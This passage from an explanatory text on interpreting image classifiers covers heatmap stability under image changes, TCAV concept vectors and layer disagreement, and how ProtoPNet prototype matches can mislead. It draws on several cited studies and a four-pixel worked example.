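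For each change, they increased the strength until the probability of the correct class had fallen by about 10%. They measured the correlation between the new heatmap and the one it should have matched, then divided the area under the correlation curve by the area under the probability curve. A score below 1 means the explanation was less stable than the prediction. The table shows their ResNet50 results, averaged over the three colour changes and the three geometric ones.

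| Method | Colour changes | Geometric changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Deconvolution | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Every method was less stable under geometric changes, and plain gradients were among the worst. Training with stronger augmentation made little difference.

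Guided Backpropagation looks excellent on stability, but it and Deconvolution did poorly when Tětková and Hansen blacked out the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Earlier work by Nie and colleagues had shown that both methods partly reconstruct the picture instead of reflecting the model, and a reconstruction moves with the picture. The LRP methods did well on both tests. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend multiplying a Grad-CAM map by Guided Backpropagation to recover fine detail, but some of that detail may reflect the picture more than the model.

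Tětková and Hansen did not test Grad-CAM, and their six changes did not include a flip, which was used only in training some of the networks. Rotating an image by a few degrees requires estimating new pixel values between the old ones, whereas a flip only reorders them. But a flip moves the content much further, and a network can be less invariant to it. The experiment is a good reason to test heatmaps directly, but its figures can't be used to estimate how they will do.

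Their measure is also a form of pixel similarity, applied to heatmaps. Shifting a finely speckled gradient map by a single pixel can remove most of its correlation with the original, while the same shift barely affects the correlation for an enlarged 7 × 7 map. Part of a deep layer's apparent stability may come from this coarseness, so maps from different layers should be reduced to the same size before comparison. Displaying both orientations on the same colour scale also helps. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues note that most software scales each map to its own maximum, which makes a weak map look as strong as an intense one. They set the scale by the 99th percentile over a whole set of maps.

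Their own study compared 13 heatmap methods on photographs of barley grains with a fungal infection or missing skin. No method came first on every measure. An average of all the methods' maps, adjusted to a common scale, did better on many measures than a method picked at random, so it may be a reasonable choice when there is no time to compare the methods.

Heatmaps can also show how augmentation changes a model. Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025), in *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, compare the Grad-CAM maps of networks trained with and without each of seven augmentations on CIFAR-10. They report that different augmentations produce different patterns in the maps, though the results of their measures were not clear-cut. Flips were not among the seven, but the same design would suit them, by training one network with flips and one without and comparing how each network's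 maps change when the picture is mirrored.

### Vision transformers

A standard vision transformer keeps the same 14 × 14 grid of tokens at every layer, so a heatmap from a deep layer is no coarser than one from an early layer. But self-attention mixes information between tokens, and by the last layers the token in the top left corner may carry information about a horse on the right. A heatmap drawn on the grid can therefore put evidence in the wrong place.

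The last layer can be useless for Grad-CAM. Many vision transformers predict the label from an extra token that does not belong to any patch. The patch tokens output by the final block cannot affect this label, so their derivatives are all zero and the map is blank. The map has to use patch tokens from before the last self-attention step, which can still affect the label.

### Fitting a concept direction

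A heatmap that marks a zebra's flank leaves open whether the network responded to the stripes, the shape or the colour. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, propose testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to answer this kind of question:

1. Collect pictures with the concept, such as striped objects, and random pictures for comparison. Around 30 concept pictures were enough in one of their examples.
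2. Record the activations of both sets at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its weights form the concept vector v, which points from the random pictures towards the striped ones.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the derivative of the "zebra" score in the direction v. It is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the score.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures with a positive derivative, known as the TCAV score.

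Even a set of random pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different comparison pictures. They keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The classifier in step 3 tests whether a layer contains the concept, and the derivative in step 4 tests whether the model's score depends on it. A flip can change the classifier's result without changing the derivative. In the pooled layer of the four-pixel network, t is (4, 0) and its mirror image A is (0, 4). Suppose the concept is "strong edge" and all the examples are bright on the left. The concept vector is then (1, 0), which gives t a value of 4 and A a value of 0, so the classifier finds the concept only in t. But the network's score is the sum of both channels, so its derivative along (1, 0) is 1 for either picture. The TCAV score therefore doesn't change under the flip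 and doesn't reveal that the classifier missed the concept in A.

Adding the mirror image of every example and every comparison picture solves the problem here. The vector becomes proportional to (1, 1), and t and A get equal values. The argument for the linear model trained on flipped pictures also applies to a layer's channels, provided that a flip only rearranges the values in that layer.

Kim and colleagues also checked which layers contain which concepts. In GoogLeNet, classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, so a colour concept doesn't need a deep layer. Classifiers for people and objects became more accurate with depth.

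"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" compares concepts with heatmaps in an experiment where the researchers could estimate the right answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions printed on them, then removed the captions to see whether the networks relied more on the picture or the caption. For taxis, the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this result. Fifty people who were shown heatmaps correctly judged which mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

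### Why layers disagree about a concept

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examine whether a concept vector in one layer can mean the same as a vector in a later layer. They call two vectors consistent if adding the first to the earlier activations always has the same effect as adding the second to the later ones. If f is the part of the network between the layers, this means

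f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for the activations a of every input.

A single ReLU can break this consistency. Adding 1 to a value of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to a value of −3 leaves the output at zero, so no fixed v₂ matches both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistency is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats every time the activations move by v₁. A trained network is unlikely to have that form. In a ResNet50, even vectors optimized for consistency did not match exactly, though ordinary concept vectors matched better than random ones.

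Different layers can therefore give contradictory results for the same concept. To study this, Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which they control which shapes, colours and textures define each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score at one layer and lower it at the next, although concept classifiers were over 93% accurate at every layer. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" raised the score for tigers and leopards at a late layer but appeared to have no effect at earlier layers.

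To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues scored each combination of concept and class from 0, if the layers were evenly split on the direction of the effect, to 1, if they all agreed. Three layers out of four on one side would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the ImageNet network, so the layers usually agreed. But 23% of combinations for Elements and 14% for the ImageNet network scored 0.5 or less. The researchers recommend fitting concepts at several layers. A single layer may be fine for most concepts, but the user can't tell which ones without trying other layers.

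### Concepts with a position

Concept vectors can also depend on where the concept appears, because Kim and colleagues fit each vector to the activations at all positions without averaging them. In the last group of a ResNet50, such a vector has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries, compared with 2,048 after averaging over positions. If the saddles in the example pictures are mostly on the left, the classifier can learn "saddle on the left", and flipping a picture may then change its answer.

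Nicolson and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They fitted separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right, and tested a model that had to recognize "striped triangles on the left". The left-hand stripes had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand stripes often did no better than random vectors. The method is therefore useful for testing whether a model treats left and right alike. If it does, mirrored versions of a concept should affect its score equally. Nicolson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of position-specific vectors in transformers.

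Arranging the vector's entries by position and plotting the length of the part at each position shows which areas matter most, and can reveal an unintended preference. When the examples had stripes everywhere, the averages over many vectors were nearly even, but individual vectors could still favour one side. For a flip test, it is therefore better to check the vector in use than the average of several.

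Averaging over positions removes this problem, but concepts that often appear together can still share a vector. Nicolson and colleagues trained a model on pictures where only triangles were red. "Red" got a high TCAV score for striped triangles, even though the model classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly whatever their colour. If most saddled horses in the examples face left, the vector for "saddle" may likewise partly represent "facing left", and adding mirrored examples helps to separate the two.

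All of this assumes that the classifier can find the concept. On skin lesions, Nicolson and colleagues reached only 50% to 65% accuracy for medical concepts with random comparison pictures, and 60% to 75% with pictures that doctors had marked as lacking the concept. They reached 80% to 90% for irrelevant features such as rulers and dark corners. When a classifier's accuracy is close to 50%, we learn very little from a concept surviving a flip.

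### Prototypes that stop looking alike

Prototype networks use a deep layer to explain a label by comparing parts of pictures. The best-known example, ProtoPNet, learns a set of typical patches for each class, such as the head of a particular bird. For a new picture, it measures the distance d between each position in its last convolutional layer and each prototype, and converts it into the similarity

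log((d + 1)/(d + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and classifies the picture from these values. Each prototype corresponds to a real training patch, so the user can see both patches side by side.

Taking the maximum over positions lets a head match on either side of the picture. For a head facing left to match one facing right, the features inside the patch must also be insensitive to the flip, as with the fall and rise channels.

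In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues show that patches can be close in this layer without looking alike. They trained three ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 bird species, then added noise too faint for people to see, chosen so that the prototype of a bird's head would match the bird's stomach. The networks still classified the species correctly, but assigned a very high similarity to a head and a stomach.

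The opposite failure can occur without specially designed noise in the test picture. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained the networks with the training pictures of half the species saved as low-quality JPEGs. The network found sensible matches for a compressed test picture from one of these species, but the similarity dropped sharply for the uncompressed original, which looks nearly the same to a person. The network had evidently learned to use traces of compression, though a user who saw the matching patches would have assumed it was using beaks and feathers.

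The first experiment uses an attack, so it doesn't show how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that prototype networks usually give understandable explanations. The second experiment is more worrying in practice because datasets often combine pictures from different sources. The similarity score may be faithful to the network even when the pair of patches misleads the user about what the score is based on. A comparison at a deeper layer is closer to the model's decision but can be harder for a person to interpret.

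Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on deliberately disturbed pictures and using augmentation both made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat. Augmentation with flips would make the matches more robust only to flips. Before trusting the matches, it is worth changing one visible property at a time, such as colour, sharpness or orientation, to see which changes reduce the similarity. The matching regions that Kenny and colleagues add to ordinary training examples need the same check because they also come from a network's internal features.

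### Using one layer for both purposes

A heatmap and a concept list do not have to come from different depths. Suppose a researcher averages a convolutional layer over its positions and fits a concept vector v for "saddle" to the result, using mirrored copies of all the examples. If A_ij is the list of channel values at one position, then

v · (average of A_ij) = average of (v · A_ij).

The value for the whole picture is therefore the average of the values at each position. The average shows whether the layer contains a saddle, and the individual values show where. If v gives equal weights to channels that a flip swaps, the value for the whole picture is invariant and the map of individual values is equivariant.

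In the four-pixel network, applying the vector (1, 1) to the filter channels gives the map [4, 4, 0] for t and [0, 4, 4] for A, both with an average of 8/3. An explanation for a directional concept, such as "brighter on the left" or "facing left", should distinguish the two images. The vector (1, −1) does this, giving averages of 8/3 for t and −8/3 for A. Averaging over positions keeps this information as long as the two channels remain separate, but a layer that has already added them together no longer contains it.
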